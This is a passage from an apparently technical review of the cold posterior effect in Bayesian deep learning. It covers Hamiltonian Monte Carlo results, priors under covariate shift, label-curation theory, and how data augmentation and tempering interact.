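Wenzel and colleagues call their tests on the amount of data inconclusive. A harmful prior should do the most damage when data are scarce, and this held on IMDB but not on CIFAR-10. Noci and colleagues argue for a more direct test, which finds the best temperature for each dataset size instead of comparing $T = 1$ with SGD. Their results strongly link the cold posterior effect to the prior, but they could also produce it with data augmentation alone or with artificially cleaned labels alone, so they expect no single fix.

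### Temperatures in earlier papers

Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used temperatures below 1, often without drawing attention to it. Four of these papers sampled the posteriors of deep networks, and two of the four had used a low temperature by accident. A mistake in the code of Li and colleagues (2016) produced a temperature of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The first version of the 2020 paper that introduced the cyclical step sizes had an unintended temperature of $1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, about 0.0045, and a later version added a study of tempering. Heek and Kalchbrenner (2020) used 1/5 because they counted each example five times to allow for data augmentation, and Leimkuhler and colleagues (2019) used temperatures below 0.001.

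Papers on variational training had also weighted the KL term with temperatures below 1. *Noisy natural gradient as variational inference* (2018) used 1/2 and 1/10, and Osawa and colleagues (2019) used 1/5 and 1/10, again to allow for data augmentation. Ashukha and colleagues (2020) used values from 0.001 down to 0.00001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that had performed well at $T = 1$.

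The survey shows that cooling helped in more than one laboratory's code. It is weaker evidence that the exact posterior is bad, because a small weight on the KL term can also compensate for a poor variational approximation. The two accidental temperatures also mean that some apparent successes of Bayesian deep learning had never tested the standard posterior.

### What the experiments left open

Wenzel and colleagues concluded that their sampler was accurate enough, that the prior was at least partly to blame, and that the field needed better priors. They didn't claim to have found the cause or a fix. They recommended cold posteriors only cautiously, because running many networks for every prediction takes a lot of computation and other ways of building ensembles may be more practical.

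The direction of the effect was also puzzling. Statisticians had already studied tempering as a remedy for misspecified models, but they mostly recommended temperatures above 1, which make the posterior respond more slowly to the data. Deep networks seemed to need temperatures below 1. One possible explanation is that they are misspecified in a different way, by assuming too much label noise.

Yao doubted that the effect needed an explanation specific to neural networks. He simulated linear regressions with 100 observations and 20 coefficients. On average over many datasets, the exact posterior predicted slightly worse than a variational approximation with too little spread. A reader of the post asked whether the true coefficients had been drawn from the prior. If they weren't, the exact posterior is not guaranteed to predict best, even if the regression equation and the noise are right.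 The same applies to any real dataset, because the true labels of photographs don't come from a network whose weights were drawn from a Gaussian prior.

Researchers still treat the effect as a possible sign of misspecification, as Cheng and colleagues did in November 2026, but they no longer assume that colder is always better. In *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2025), Ng, van der Heide and colleagues estimate the temperature from the data, treating it as a model parameter. Their method predicted about as well as a search over many temperatures and took far less computation, but it does not explain why the effect occurs.

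## Sampling the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Wenzel and colleagues left out the step that corrects a sampler's errors, so the poor predictions at $T = 1$ could have come from the sampler instead of the posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram, Hoffman and Wilson (2021) included that step and sampled the posteriors of two similar networks, almost regardless of how much computation it took. Without data augmentation, the standard posterior gave better predictions than ordinary training, but it did surprisingly badly on corrupted images.

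### How the sampler works

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface. The height of the surface is the energy $U(\theta)$, the negative log posterior. Each new sample takes three stages:

1. Draw a random momentum $m$ from a standard Gaussian.
2. Let the particle slide for many small steps of size $\Delta$. In each step, change $m$ by $-\frac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(\theta)$, move $\theta$ by $\Delta m$, then change $m$ by $-\frac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(\theta)$ again.
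3. Compare the total energy $H = U(\theta) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2$ before and after the slide. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}})$, and otherwise keep the old ones.

If HMC simulated the motion exactly, $H$ would stay constant and every move would be accepted. With finite steps $H$ drifts, and rejecting some moves removes the resulting bias. (The published pseudocode mistakenly divides one log density by another instead of subtracting them.) In short CIFAR-10 runs without the acceptance test, raising the step size from 0.00001 to 0.0005 worsened the NLL from 0.331 to 0.895.

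The slide also has to be long enough to reach new weights. Under a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, a slide of length $\pi\sigma/2$ takes the particle through a quarter of a full back-and-forth swing. Its final position then depends only on the random momentum, so the new sample is independent of the last one. Izmailov and colleagues used the prior's $\sigma$ in this formula because they expected the prior to set the posterior's scale. In their samples, most weights did vary about as much under the posterior as under the prior.

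### The cost of one posterior

On CIFAR-10, with a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 steps. Each step requires computing the gradient over the whole training set rather than a small batch. The team spread the work over 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, and used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images so that each chip got the same number.

Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains, which are independent runs from different random starting points. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the next 240. Each sample took about an hour, and at that speed a chain takes about 12 days. The three chains together used as much computation as 60 million passes through the data, while the SGD baseline made 500 passes. The team used HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and did not propose it as a practical method.

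They also changed the image network, a ResNet-20. They replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which treats each image separately. They replaced ReLU with Swish, a similar but smooth function, because it made HMC accept more moves. They left out data augmentation, partly because it makes the energy random.

### Accuracy at the standard temperature

The CIFAR-10 accuracies at $T = 1$ were:

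| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% |
| Ensemble of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% |
| Sampler of Wenzel and colleagues, retuned | 87.5% |
| Mean-field | 86.5% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% |

HMC also had the best accuracy and NLL on CIFAR-100 and the IMDB reviews. Even a short IMDB chain of 80 samples reached 86.6% accuracy and an NLL of 0.311. The methods differed less in calibration error, although the single SGD network was the worst on the image datasets.

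The team tuned both the HMC prior and the SGD weight decay on held-out data, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the lack of augmentation hurt the SGD network. With augmentation and all 50,000 images, the SGD baseline of Wenzel and colleagues reached 92.2%, which is higher than HMC's accuracy here. The near-exact posterior therefore outperformed SGD when both used the same unaugmented images, but it was not the best available classifier.

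The advantage came from averaging the HMC samples, since Izmailov and colleagues report that each sample on its own is worse than an SGD solution. In Zhang's terms, the posterior has a high training loss $G$ but a low test loss $B$, so cooling the posterior would indicate underfitting only if it also lowered $B$.

### Temperature and augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on IMDB at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, with 40 samples at each. Accuracy and NLL were both best at $T = 1$. Colder posteriors improved only the calibration error, and only slightly.

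They did not repeat this sweep with HMC on CIFAR-10. Their evidence about temperature there comes from the code of Wenzel and colleagues, which they ran with and without augmentation:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T = 1$ | Accuracy, $T = 0.1$ | NLL, $T = 1$ | NLL, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
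| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped with augmentation but hurt without it, whichever normalisation the network used. Augmentation added at most about one point of accuracy for the standard posterior ($T = 1$), but six to nine points at $T = 0.1$. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that augmentation in effect increases the amount of data, which should make the posterior narrower.

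This is strong evidence that augmentation produces most of the effect in this network, but it comes from two temperatures and an approximate sampler. The result also differs from Wenzel and colleagues' test without augmentation or batch normalisation, where accuracy at $T = 1$ was almost three points higher and cooling raised it slightly. Neither team found that cooling improved the NLL in that setting.

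### Prior width and shape

Wenzel and colleagues had blamed the Gaussian prior, so Izmailov and colleagues varied its width, running one chain of 40 samples for each setting. A very narrow prior hurt accuracy on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, while a very wide one did little harm, and every width they tried beat SGD.

They suggest that a wide prior favours networks that make very confident predictions, and that widening it further changes little once the probabilities are already near 0 or 1. Individual samples can then be overconfident even when their average is not. For some test images, HMC samples gave the true label a probability near 1 at some points in the chain and near 0 at others.

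The shape of the prior mattered even less. On IMDB, a logistic prior, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, reached 86.9%, and a mixture of two Gaussians reached 86.3%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the network's architecture affects which functions are plausible more than the prior on its weights does. Their experiments support this for test data that resemble the training data.

### How exact the samples are

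No test can prove that a sampler has found the whole posterior. Izmailov and colleagues used a standard check called $\hat R$, which compares the variance of a quantity across all chains with its average variance within a single chain. If the chains explore the same region, the ratio is close to 1.

About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB had an $\hat R$ below 1.1. Most weights did too, but some had very large values, so the chains were sampling different distributions for those weights. This may be harmless, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing any prediction. But such swaps can't explain the roughly 9% of CIFAR-10 probabilities with an $\hat R$ above 1.1, so the team's statement that they found no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions is too strong.

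Comparing the predictions directly gives a better idea of the error. One HMC chain chose the same label as the other two combined on 94.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Agreement with HMC was 91.5% for the ensemble, 91.0% for the sampler of Wenzel and colleagues, and 88.8% for mean-field inference. HMC is therefore the best reference of these methods, but it isn't exact. If the chains missed part of the posterior, the true average could have an accuracy above or below 89.6%.

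### Corrupted images

Researchers often recommend Bayesian methods when test images differ from the training images, because averaging over many plausible networks should help. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to the CIFAR-10 test images. They used 16 corruptions at five strengths.

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
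|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Langevin sampler with small batches | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Ensemble of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

HMC ranked first on clean images but last on corrupted ones, although its gap there from the single SGD network is well within the variation between runs. The small-batch Langevin sampler almost matched HMC on clean images and beat it by eight points on corrupted ones. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the robustness of earlier Bayesian methods may be a sign that they approximate the posterior poorly.

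HMC's uncertainty was still useful for detecting unfamiliar images. A randomly chosen house number received a less confident prediction than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photograph 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. HMC's failure was in classifying familiar objects in altered images.

### A pixel that is always dark

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights that the training data leave free. (Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.)

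Take images with two pixels. The first pixel, $x_1$, is 1 in bright images and 0 in dim ones. The second, $x_2$, is 0 in every training image. A network with one ReLU unit gives the label "bright" the score

$$4\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + w x_2) - 2$$

and the logistic function turns this score into a probability. Suppose the data fix all the weights except $w$, which has a standard Gaussian prior.

Like the second weight in the linear regression example, $w$ has no effect on predictions for the training data, so its exact posterior is the same as its prior, and MAP training drives it to zero. The table gives the probability of "bright" when the second pixel lights up in a test image.

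| Second pixel | MAP, bright image | MAP, dim image | Posterior average, bright image | Posterior average, dim image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

In the last row, the Bayesian network classifies both images as bright. A value of 10 is extreme for one pixel, but 100 always-dark pixels that each rise to 1 have the same effect, because the sum of their 100 weights also has a standard deviation of 10.

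The ReLU keeps the errors from canceling. In a dim image, a negative $w$ leaves the unit at zero and the answer stays correct, while a large positive $w$ makes the network confidently wrong. In linear regression, the errors cancel and only the spread grows.

The same prior therefore regularises the MAP network by removing $w$, but adds noise to the Bayesian network by keeping $w$ at the prior's full width. Cooling the whole posterior to $T = 0.01$ cuts the standard deviation of $w$ to 0.1, which turns the last row into the middle one, while tempering only the likelihood leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

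### From one pixel to real images

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that a first-layer weight keeps its prior whenever its input is always zero and the prior treats it as independent of the other weights. With the usual Gaussian prior, the result extends to any linear combination of inputs that never varies. If two pixels are equal in every training image, for example, the difference between their weights keeps its prior. (Their formal proof that the average prediction changes assumes bounds on the other weights, which a Gaussian prior doesn't provide.)

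In a convolutional network, one dark pixel is harmless because each filter applies the same weights across the whole image. The problem arises when some combination of pixel values is the same in every small patch. Shifting an image preserves such patterns, but adding noise breaks them. This fits the results on MNIST, where the Bayesian networks coped best with shifted, rotated, sheared and rescaled digits.

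A more direct test added noise to MNIST digits only along chosen directions. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation in the training images badly hurt the Bayesian network but hardly affected the MAP network. The two networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. The sampled weights matched the prior almost exactly in the low-variation directions, while the MAP weights were close to zero there.

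The same problem can appear without any corruption when the training set is tiny, because ordinary test digits then light up pixels that the network has never seen lit:

| MNIST training examples | MAP accuracy | HMC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

Approximations that need less compute than HMC partly avoid this problem. On MNIST with Gaussian noise, MAP scored 70.6%, mean-field inference 62.5% and HMC 43.2%. When two pixels always match, the mean-field distribution over the difference between their weights is often too narrow, which makes the predictions more robust here. But when a single pixel is always dark, mean-field inference returns its weight to the prior and has the same problem as HMC.

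Cooling the posterior is an unreliable fix. In their first paper, Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC at $T = 0.001$ matched SGD on noisy MNIST digits, and they expected cooling to help on CIFAR-10-C too. In the follow-up, cooling helped against noise, did little for most other corruptions and reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The cold and standard posteriors in the clean-image comparison had different prior variances, so temperature may not account for all of the drop in accuracy.

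### A prior that follows the data

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose narrowing the prior only where the training inputs don't vary. Their EmpCov prior gives each first-layer unit's weights the distribution

$$\mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\,\Sigma_x + \epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. The prior uses the images but not their labels. If it reduced the standard deviation of $w$ to 0.01 in the two-pixel example, a dim image with the second pixel at 10 would have a 0.14 probability of being bright, instead of 0.54.

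For a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network with EmpCov came close to an ensemble of ten networks on many corruptions, though it still did worse than MAP when the contrast changed.

The first prior did little to protect the MNIST network against fog and brightness corruptions, which raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant to every pixel changes a filter's output in proportion to the sum of the filter's weights, so the team designed a second prior that pulls this sum towards zero. The second prior greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions but did not help with Gaussian noise.

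EmpCov can also lower accuracy. The team added pixels to MNIST that revealed the correct label during training but not at test time. Because these pixels varied a lot, EmpCov gave them a wide prior, which lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. The prior replaces general uncertainty with the assumption that whatever never varied in training doesn't matter. This assumption works for random noise, but it would be wrong if a new input carried real information.

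These results narrow the scope of the first paper's conclusion that there is no strong evidence against standard Gaussian priors. On MNIST, Laplace and Student-t priors did not solve the problem either, nor did changing the Gaussian's width; the prior had to have different widths in different directions.

### Later evidence

Researchers still dispute how far augmentation explains the cold posterior effect. In the 2023 preprint of their review, which Statistical Science published in May 2026, Arbel and colleagues wrote that augmentation does not fully account for the effect, which they regarded as unexplained. Cheng and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which the effect persisted under a more principled treatment of augmentation.

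Cheng and colleagues used no augmentation in their own experiments, yet cooling still helped mean-field inference a lot, so augmentation can't be the only reason cooling helps practical methods. This is compatible with the HMC results because the mean-field approximation may be the cause.

Izmailov and colleagues warned in 2021 against judging true Bayesian neural networks by approximations that need less computation. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?* (2025) supports that warning with tests of variational inference, the Laplace approximation, small-batch Langevin sampling and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD visits late in training. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in stages. The approximate methods tested updated inconsistently and forgot earlier data when new data arrived.

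## Cleaned labels and data augmentation

When Izmailov and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment without data augmentation, cooling no longer helped. The prior stayed the same, which suggests that the problem lies in the likelihood, at least for that network. A likelihood can assume that labels are less reliable than they are, and training on altered copies of images can change how much each label counts. In either case, a temperature below 1 would correct a mistake in the model.

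### Labels that several people agreed on

Aitchison's argument in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* starts from how people build image datasets. The creator of CIFAR-10 told the student labellers that including a doubtful image was worse than leaving out a good one, and personally checked every label. The builders of ImageNet required several online workers to agree on each label.

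Aitchison simplifies this to a rule. A number $S$ of labellers look at an image and choose labels independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If one labeller chooses "cat" with probability $p$, three labellers all choose it with probability $p^3$. The log-likelihood of that label is then $3\log p$, which is the same as tempering the usual likelihood at $T = 1/3$. In general,

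$$p(\text{all choose } y) = p_y^S, \qquad p(\text{left out}) = 1 - \sum_y p_y^S$$

If each of three labellers chooses cat with probability 0.9 and dog with probability 0.1, the image enters the dataset labelled as a cat with probability 0.729 and as a dog with probability 0.001. The remaining 0.27 is the probability that the labellers disagree and discard the image. Wenzel and colleagues could assign the probability left over by tempering only to an extra label that can never occur. Here it is the probability of disagreement, which does occur, although the published dataset doesn't record it.

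Dividing 0.729 by 0.73 would make the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1, but it would discard evidence. An image that all the labellers agreed on probably lies far from the boundary between classes, so its presence in the dataset is informative even without its label.

The discarded images are informative too. Suppose three labellers agree on the correct label for 73 of 100 images and discard the other 27. One network gives the correct label a probability of 90% on every image, and another gives it 99%. Each kept image favours the 99% network by a factor of 1.33, but each discarded image favours the 90% network by a factor of 9.1. The kept images alone favour the 99% network by about a billion to one, while all 100 together strongly favour the 90% network. A tempered likelihood leaves out the discarded images, so it pushes towards more confidence than the full curation model would.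 Including the discarded images would require knowing which ones they were, or at least the distribution they came from.

### Tests of the curation theory

Aitchison simulated curated data from a known Gaussian process. With the full likelihood, including the discarded inputs, $T = 1$ was best. When training ignored curation, with four labellers, $T = 1$ was still about best on test data that included the discarded inputs. The best temperature fell, roughly as $1/S$ for $S$ labellers, only when the test data excluded those inputs too. Cooling therefore helped in this simulation because the test data was filtered in the same way as the training data, and it might not help on unfiltered images.

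For a test on real images, Aitchison used CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The labellers all agreed on almost half the images. He trained on the full 10,000 and tested on the usual training set. Cooling helped a lot when he trained on the single original labels, and far less when he trained on all the labels from CIFAR-10H.

The curation theory predicts this result, but so does any other explanation in which the usual likelihood is too weak. Using 50 labels makes the likelihood about 50 times stronger, as Aitchison acknowledges, which is almost the same as tempering it at $T = 1/50$.

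The Galaxy Zoo experiment is a better test because about 50 volunteers had classified each galaxy and nobody had removed the ambiguous ones. Aitchison compared 12,500 random galaxies with the 12,500 that the volunteers agreed on most, using 2,500 from each set for training. Cooling reduced the test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies, but by only about 20% on the random ones. Both runs used randomly rotated images, so augmentation alone can't explain the difference, though it may explain why cooling helped at all on the random galaxies.

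Adding wrong labels to CIFAR-10 weakened the cold posterior effect and eventually reversed it. Aitchison takes this as evidence that a bad prior isn't the cause. But a prior that favours unsure networks does less harm when the labels are noisy, so a bad prior could also explain the result.

Tempering the likelihood also greatly improved the MAP estimate in a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation. For a single network, tempering only weakens weight decay, so this gain can't come from a narrower posterior.

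Noci and colleagues produced the effect by cleaning labels artificially but did not find it in a real curated dataset. They pointed out that the theory predicts the same best temperature for any number of training images, since removing images at random doesn't change how many people checked each label. According to Marek and colleagues, the effect in the experiment was stronger on smaller datasets.

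The dependence on augmentation is a more serious problem for the theory, because CIFAR-10 has the same carefully checked labels with or without it. The high agreement among labellers in CIFAR-10H led Aitchison to suggest an effective $S$ that could exceed 10, which implies a best temperature of 0.1 or lower. Yet without augmentation, cooling ResNet-20 to 0.1 made its predictions worse. Perhaps the labellers' choices were less independent than the theory assumes, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than $p^S$ implies.

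### Stating how noisy the labels are

The argument that a likelihood can be too weak for clean labels does not depend on a theory of how people cleaned them. Adlam and colleagues suggest imagining that an image is labeled a second time. The two labels would almost never differ on a clean benchmark, but they would differ 41% of the time under a two-class Gaussian process whose scores have a prior variance of 1.

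Kapoor and colleagues make a similar calculation in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*. Suppose that, before seeing an image's label, every combination of class probabilities is equally likely. With $C$ classes, seeing the label once raises its average probability only to $2/(C+1)$, which is about 2% for 100 classes. Tempering the likelihood at $T = 0.01$ has the same effect as seeing the label 100 times, and raises the average to 50.5%.

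The 2% figure exaggerates the problem, because a network uses the same weights for every image and so learns about each image from the others. But it does show that the usual likelihood does not include the information that the labels are reliable.

The noisy Dirichlet model adds one. It multiplies the prior by a factor for each training image:

$$\prod_{c=1}^{C} p(c \mid x, \theta)^{\alpha - 1}$$

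The user chooses $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the factor has no effect, and below 1 it favours weights that give some classes a probability near zero. The factor doesn't depend on the image's label. In the calculation above, the average probability of the observed label becomes $(1+\alpha)/(1+C\alpha)$, so $\alpha = 0.01$ gives 50.5% at $T = 1$, the same as tempering at $T = 0.01$.

This factor becomes infinite when any class probability reaches zero, which makes it unstable in training. Kapoor and colleagues therefore use a Gaussian approximation that turns classification into regression on the network's raw scores. At $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the target is about −0.3 for the correct class and −20.7 for every other class, with variances of 0.7 and 13.8. (The published formula swaps $\alpha$ and 1, which would give all the classes almost the same target.)

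They tested the approximation on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, data augmentation and a small-batch Langevin sampler. The standard likelihood did best at $T = 0.001$. The noisy Dirichlet model with $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ was already close to its best accuracy at $T = 1$, so cooling made little difference. The best $\alpha$ and the best temperature both changed with the fraction of labels they corrupted, as they should if these settings represent label noise.

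Marek and colleagues show that the approximation changes the likelihood as well as the prior, replacing the usual likelihood with a quadratic term. Neither the new prior nor the quadratic term matched a cold posterior's accuracy on its own. The experiment therefore shows that a model with a stated noise level can work without cooling, but it does not show that changing the prior is enough.

The method of sharpening the likelihood also matters. Dividing the network's scores by $T$ before converting them to probabilities keeps their sum at 1. If a coin lands heads once, and all values for its probability of heads were equally likely beforehand, the posterior average is 0.67. Tempering at $T = 0.1$ raises it to 0.92, and lower temperatures bring it close to 1. Dividing the scores instead cannot raise it above 0.75, because as $T$ approaches 0, the likelihood becomes the same for every value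 above one half. On CIFAR-10, Kapoor and colleagues found that dividing the scores did not remove the cold posterior effect at any temperature.

The two methods differ by the sum of the sharpened probabilities, which rewards confident outputs. In Aitchison's theory, this sum is the probability that the labellers agree.

### How augmentation loosens the fit

Suppose augmentation can turn an image into any of $K$ versions. At each training step, the sampler uses one at random. On average, it therefore follows the gradient of

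$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p(y \mid t_j(x), \theta)$$

where $t_j(x)$ is version $j$ of the image. Each version has a weight of $1/K$, so together they count as one image. The same thing happens in variational training.

The effect on the fit depends on how closely the versions are related. In the one-weight regression from earlier, four observations averaging 2 gave a posterior mean of 1.60 and a standard deviation of 0.45. Suppose each observation has three altered copies whose outputs depend on entirely different weights. Each original then counts only a quarter as much, so the mean falls to 1.00 and the standard deviation rises to 0.71. If the copies are identical to the originals, the mean and standard deviation stay the same.

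Kapoor and colleagues reproduced the unrelated case in Gaussian process regression by shifting copies too far from the original points to have any connection to them. The fit became looser as the number of versions of each point rose from one to four and then ten. They also ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a small two-class problem with four mirror images of each point. The mirror images worsened the fit, and tempering at $T = 0.1$ made it nearly perfect. Errors from small batches can't be the cause there because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was run without them.

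In their CIFAR-10 experiments, augmentation raised the NLL on the original training images over a wide range of temperatures. Cooling then improved both the training fit and the test results, so augmentation worsened underfitting in Zhang's sense. The worse training fit alone wouldn't show this, because augmentation usually improves predictions on new images.

The best temperature for test NLL also changed with the type of augmentation:

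| Augmentation | Approximate versions per image | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical flips | 2 | 1 |
| Crops, with or without flips | 100 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| AugMix, a very varied mixture of changes | Many more | 0.0001 or lower |

Flips needed no cooling, since a flipped photograph has much in common with the original. If the $K$ versions of an image were unrelated, $T = 1/K$ would give each one full weight, so flips, which produce two versions, would need a temperature of 0.5.

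### Copies that share one label

Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, work out how much the copies should count. In their simplest example, the task is to estimate an average from observations with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Augmentation makes $B$ copies of each observation and adds independent noise with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ to each copy. The copies share the original observation's error, so treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence. Tempering the likelihood corrects this exactly at

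$$T = \frac{\sigma_\eta^2 + B\sigma^2}{\sigma_\eta^2 + \sigma^2}$$

This temperature is never below 1, which seems to contradict the cold posterior effect. The difference is only in the counting. Bachmann and colleagues start by giving every copy full weight, while the usual code gives all the copies of an image a total weight of 1. Dividing their temperature by $B$ converts it to the usual scale. For ten copies and an original noise variance of 1:

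| Variance added to each copy | Temperature with full weight for every copy | Temperature on the usual scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 0.19 |

The formula also shows that, with the correct temperature, copies of one observation never provide more information than the observation itself, however many there are. This answers the objection that counting copies would let unlimited copies overwhelm the prior. Because the copies add no information, the example shows why augmentation creates a need for cooling, but not why augmentation with cooling beats using no augmentation. Real augmentation does add knowledge, such as the fact that a flipped cat is still a cat.

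Bachmann and colleagues extend the argument to regression, where the correct weight depends on how much the true function changes under augmentation. If the function doesn't change, the augmented copies add no information and each original should count once, which means $T = 1$ on the usual scale.

They tested this with networks built to respond in nearly the same way when an image is flipped or rotated. Adding quarter-turn rotations to the augmentation lowered the best temperature considerably for an ordinary ResNet-20, but barely changed it for the version built for rotations. A network that was almost unaffected by its augmentations did nearly as well at the usual $T = 1$ as at its best temperature. When they added random rotations of 10 degrees, which this design does not handle, cooling was needed again.

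These experiments are strong evidence that augmentation causes the effect through the network's response to altered images. They fit the theory less well than they seem to, because the theory concerns the true function and the experiments changed the network. Flipping a photograph doesn't change its true label, so the theory, taken literally, recommends $T = 1$ for both networks. A more natural explanation is that an ordinary network has to learn from the altered copies that changes like flipping don't affect the label, while the other network has this built in.

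### Likelihoods that include the augmentation

Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, asked whether the effect arises because ordinary augmentation has no valid likelihood. In the earlier example of a photograph and its mirror image, averaging the logarithms gave the correct label a probability of 0.60. With only two classes, the other label gets 0.24, so the probabilities add up to only 0.84. Nabarro and colleagues instead average the network's outputs over the versions before taking the logarithm, so the probabilities always add up to 1.

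They tried averaging the probabilities and averaging the raw scores across versions of an image, which can give very different results. Suppose a network gives one version scores of 10 and −10 for two classes, and another version scores of −1 and 1. Averaging the scores gives the first class a probability of 99.99%, while averaging the probabilities gives it 56%. Averaging probabilities therefore penalises a network whose answer changes between versions, whereas averaging scores can let one very confident answer hide the change.

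There are too many possible crops to average over all of them. The team used eight random versions at a time, which gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, or fixed eight versions per image in advance, which makes the calculation exact. They then sampled a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

Without augmentation, cooling made little difference. With augmentation, it helped under three of the four valid likelihoods. It did not help under the fourth, which averaged the scores over eight fixed augmented versions of each input and gave clearly the worst predictions. Averaging probabilities over random versions at $T = 0.001$ gave the best overall result.

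An invalid likelihood therefore doesn't cause the effect. Nabarro and colleagues argue that augmentation makes the model more accurate, so the absence of the effect without augmentation is misleading. They suspect the cause is curation or the prior.

Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the data badly, since no labeller looks at every crop before choosing a label. The counting argument also still applies, because the valid likelihoods give each image a total weight of 1. Cooling helped under these likelihoods too, as expected if a weight of 1 is too little for a network that learns something new from each augmented version of an image.

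### Which disagreements are real

The studies differ in network, data and inference method:

| Study | Network and data | Inference | Cooling without augmentation | Cooling with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izmailov and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Small-batch sampler | Hurt | Helped |
| Nabarro and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Small-batch sampler | Little effect | Helped, with one exception |
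| Kapoor and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Small-batch sampler | Not reported | Helped, except with the noisy Dirichlet model |
| Aitchison | ResNet-18, Galaxy Zoo | Small-batch sampler | Not tested | Helped, most on agreed labels |
| Adlam and colleagues | Infinitely wide network, CIFAR-10 | Gaussian process sampler | Helped | Not tested |
| Cheng and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Mean-field | Helped | Not tested |

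The results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 mostly agree that cooling the posterior helps when the data are augmented and does little good otherwise. Noci and colleagues confirmed this with the original code. Nabarro and Kapoor disagree about which model is closer to the truth, but their measurements are compatible. Bachmann uses "hot" for the same posteriors that the other papers call cold.

Researchers do disagree about the role of curation. If clean labels were enough to cause the effect, it should appear in ResNet-20 without augmentation. A plausible compromise is that clean labels make a weak likelihood harmful, while augmentation weakens the likelihood in these networks.

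Adlam et al.'s result is harder to reconcile with the others. They sampled a Gaussian process that represents an infinitely wide, fully connected network with two hidden layers, using 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and no augmentation. Temperatures below 1 still improved both accuracy and log-likelihood, so augmentation isn't necessary for the effect. The approximation error of small-batch sampling can't explain this result either. The prior may be at fault, since this network has none of the built-in assumptions about images that a convolutional network has.

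Noci and colleagues also count the IMDB reviews as an exception, but they rely on the original experiment, and the more accurate Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs contradict it.

Fixing the likelihood also won't remove every benefit of cooling, since a mean-field approximation can need it even when the likelihood is correct.

### When a temperature above 1 is best

The temperatures above 1 that statisticians recommended suit the opposite problem, in which a model gives its data too much weight. According to Bachmann and colleagues, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) showed that Bayesian inference can fail when the noise varies between observations but the model assumes it is constant. Tempering with $T$ above 1 corrected this failure.

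For example, suppose the data for the one-weight model are four observations at $x = 1$ with a noise variance of 2 and four at $x = 0$ with no noise. A modeller who assumes constant noise might well use the average variance, which is 1. But only the observations at $x = 1$ contain information about the slope, and the model treats them as twice as precise as they are.

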